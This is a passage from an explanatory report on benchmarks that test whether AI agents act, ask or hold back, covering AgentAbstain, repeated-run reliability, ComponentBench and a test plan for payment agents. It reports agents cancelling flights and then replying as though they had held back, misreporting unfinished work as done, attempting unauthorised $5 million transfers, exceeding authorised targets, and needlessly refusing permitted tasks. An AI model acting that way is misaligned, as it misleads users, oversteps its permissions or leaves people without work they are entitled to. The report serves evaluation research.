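AgentAbstain labels each tool by whether it looks something up, verifies something or commits a change. In 131 pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, such as sending an email. A program checks the log for the commit action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final reply amounts to acting or holding back. The agent passes only if both its actions and its reply are correct. In the other 132 pairs, the user asks only for information, so the result depends only on GPT-5.4's judgment.

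Pairing defeats an agent that always does the same thing. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, which makes 200 tasks.

| Agent | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Average | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always stops | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | About 50 | About 50 | 50% | About 25 |
| Distinguishes most cases | 80 | 60 | 70% | 40 to 60 |

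As with StateAliasBench, an agent that ignores the details of the task will get at most a quarter of the pairs right on average, however often it acts. The last agent's result depends on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs. If the mistakes are unrelated, it gets about 48 pairs right.

Without pairs, the result would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. If acting were right in 180 of the 200 tasks, the agent that always acts would score 90%.

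#### Results

On average, the 17 models were right in 80.6% of tasks where they should act and 59.1% of tasks where they should hold back. They got both versions right in 45.7% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on pairs at 59.5%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

These two models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini was right in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should hold back, while Opus was right in 76.5% and 79.0%. The score depends on the program that runs the model. When the researchers ran Opus in OpenClaw instead of Anthropic's own software, it got 64.1% of pairs right.

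In the three scenarios where the warning appears during the work, agents held back correctly in 62.6% of runs. Of the failures, 74% came after the warning had appeared in a tool result. In another 23%, the agent never found the warning, and in the remaining 3% it acted before the warning could appear. The GPT-5 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always found the warning, so they failed mainly by going ahead despite it. The other models missed it in 8% to 20% of runs and would also benefit from looking more thoroughly.

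Liu and colleagues instructed agents to check the request first and never to guess missing details, but this helped only some models. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, because Opus held back in 40.7% of the tasks it should have carried out. A test containing only dangerous tasks would have shown Opus improving, from 79.0% to 92.9%.

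#### Refusing after acting

*Post-hoc abstention* means the agent takes the action and then replies as though it had held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. This can be worse than an ordinary mistake, because the user may read the reply and believe nothing has happened.

AgentAbstain checks the log as well as the final reply, because a judge that read only the reply would have wrongly passed 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share was about one in ten on tasks that involved changing something.

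In 17.8% of runs, the agent took no harmful action but didn't refuse, ask or explain the problem. AgentAbstain counts these runs as failures because the user has nothing to act on. Counting them as full passes would raise the best score for pairs to 74.7%.

#### Newer models and screen-based agents

The agents in AgentAbstain receive tool results as text and never see a screen, and only their own actions change the environment. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent scrolls to the end of a list or notices that a page is out of date.

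The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were already available in May 2026, and current models may do better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra also stops when it should act, or whether it would be as restrained in other settings.

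### Running the same task again

An agent that chooses correctly once may not do so the next time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. The lower figure is more relevant to an agent that makes payments, because its user needs it to work reliably.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is

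C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent pays the right invoice in 8 of 10 trials. For one run the result is 80%, for three it is 56/120 or about 47%, and for all ten it is zero. Averaging this over all tasks gives the benchmark's score for repeated success.

Even a low error rate adds up over repeated tasks. If an agent gets each weekly payment right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of going a year without a mistake.

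Removing the randomness from a model's sampling doesn't reliably make it more consistent. It raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Cosmetic changes to the desktop also lowered this share for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 61.2% on an unchanged desktop to 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes.

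An agent's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on AgentAbstain, its score for pairs stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%. But of the 251 pairs with usable results in every run, it got 113 right all three times, 88 never, and 50 only once or twice. Its decisions varied more when it should hold back than when it should act.

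### Checking what the agent saved

A test should check the file, record or setting that the agent was supposed to change, whatever the screen shows. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks, each with a program that makes this check. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the one called "Invoices" to late payments in euros. To pass, it must choose the right filters, click that table's Apply button and leave the other two tables unfiltered.

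A test that relies on the agent's account can easily miss a wrong or missing save. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, where agents worked only from screenshots. A program graded the saved files. The best agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98%. But in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation.

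Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models Artificial Analysis examined. Running the task again often didn't help, since for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. An agent that consistently misreads an invoice number could pay the wrong supplier every time and report success.

The test needs a log of every action the agent attempts, as well as the saved result, because the saved result doesn't show everything the agent did. In one AgentAbstain task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the account held less than $5,000. A test that checked only the final balance would have recorded no harm and passed all three models. The saved result also doesn't show whether the agent checked an invoice or guessed.

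Results can also depend on the agent's input. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini succeeded 83.1% of the time with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone than with both. Developers should therefore test an agent with the input it will have in use.

### A test plan for screen-based agents

A developer could combine AgentAbstain's pairs with a real interface. In the basic case, the interface shows everything the agent needs, and the agent has permission to act. The developer then hides one fact at a time, such as which invoice the user means, whose card is saved, or whether someone has already paid.

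For each hidden fact, the developer varies where the agent can find it and whether the action can be undone. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the user means by "March", but in seven of eight earlier requests the user named the month of issue, so the agent can be about 87.5% sure that they mean the invoice of 3 March. With the earlier Northwind values, the right choices are as follows.

| Where the answer is | If the agent is saving a draft | If the agent is paying |
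|---|---|---|
| On the screen | Save it | Pay |
| In a note on the invoice's details page | Open the page, then save | Open the page, then pay |
| With the user | Save a draft of the likelier invoice and say which it is | Ask, then pay |
| Nowhere the agent can reach | Save a draft of the likelier invoice and say that it is a guess | Stop |

An agent that treats every action alike would fail some of these cases. One that always asks the user would ask unnecessarily before saving a draft, and one that always picks the likelier invoice would pay without enough evidence.

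Each case that requires looking or asking should come in two versions with identical first screens. In one, the note or the user's answer identifies the March invoice, and in the other it identifies the February one. An agent that guesses will get at most one version right.

The developer also has to keep the answer out of places where the agent shouldn't be able to find it. The OSWorld 2.0 audit found that agents sometimes read an application's hidden data instead of using its interface. ComponentBench keeps the target values out of the page's text, attributes and accessibility tree, and removes labels that exist only for testing.

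Some test cases should change while the agent works. For example, a colleague could pay the invoice after the agent has checked the list but before it clicks Pay. The agent would pass if it reloaded the list just before paying, but not if it relied on its earlier check.

Some runs will fail before the agent reaches the decision, perhaps because it can't log in. OSWorld 2.0 labels a difficulty "untested" if the agent never got to it. A developer should report such runs separately, since an agent that never reached the payment form hasn't shown good judgement by not paying.

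Four hidden facts with eight cases each make 32 cases, and testing each case with ten combinations of supplier and page layout brings the total to 320. Half of these involve a payment. If the agent makes no wrong payments in those 160 cases, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would make wrong payments in less than about 1.9% of similar cases. Running each case three times shows how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't replace testing on more suppliers and layouts.

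### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Wrong commits | Runs where the agent attempted a commit action without enough evidence or permission, even if it guessed right or the software blocked it |
| Needless questions | Runs where the agent asked although it could have looked up the answer or safely gone ahead |
| Needless stops | Runs where the agent gave up although acting, looking or asking would have let it continue |
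| Checks before commits | The share of commit actions for which the log shows that the agent had checked every fact it needed |
| Cost-weighted loss | How much worse the agent's choices were than the best available ones, on average |

The fourth measure detects lucky guesses. If an agent pays the right invoice without opening the note that identifies it, the payment record looks correct, but the log shows that the agent skipped this check.

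To calculate the cost-weighted loss, the developer compares the expected value of the agent's choice with that of the best choice. When the user knows which invoice they mean, asking is worth 8 minutes. Paying without asking is worth

0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 90 = −2.5 minutes,

so the agent loses 10.5 minutes by not asking, whichever invoice turns out to be right. If the test scored only the outcome, a lucky payment would be worth 10 minutes and would look better than asking.

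The total also depends on how often each kind of case arises in use. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are tied on AgentAbstain's pairs, but Gemini more often acts when it shouldn't, and Opus more often holds back when it should act. As a rough illustration, suppose that wrongly holding back loses 10 minutes and wrongly acting loses 90. Gemini then does better if fewer than about 10% of tasks call for holding back, and Opus does better if more do. Paired tests set this share at half, so a developer should estimate it from real use.

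### Simulated users and model judges

Testing how an agent asks questions requires someone to answer them, and most benchmarks use a language model as a simulated user. The weaknesses of simulated users that distort training also distort test results. An over-helpful simulated user makes vague questions look good, and the one in AmbiBench makes permission questions look useless.

A simulated user may also know more than a real one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave their simulated user information from the scoring program and, after each failed attempt, let it explain what had gone wrong. With up to five retries, GPT-5 solved 63.2% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 55.7% when told only that it had failed. Specific feedback helps, but a real user often couldn't say where the agent went wrong.

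AgentAbstain ends a run when the agent asks a question, without answering it, so it doesn't test whether the agent would use an answer correctly. A vague question can also count as much as a precise one.

To test the agent, the developer could write the important replies to its questions in advance and use a model only to match each question to a reply. The replies should be as varied as those in the training set, and some should correct the agent. A smaller trial with real people could then show whether they understand the agent's questions and read its requests for approval.

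Model judges make errors too. AgentAbstain's judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of three people on 78 of 80 replies. But when Liu and colleagues tried two other judges on the same runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for pairs ranged from 55.1% to 64.2% depending on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini fell behind Claude Opus 4.7. A difference of a few points between two agents could therefore come from the choice of judge.

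A program should check whatever it can, such as which invoice the agent paid and whether the agent had approval. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges account for only 11.53% of the total score and answer yes-or-no checklists instead of giving an overall grade. A payment test would still need a judge to decide whether the agent's question was clear or its final message described the result honestly. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some that agree with the log, because both can miss the same mistake.
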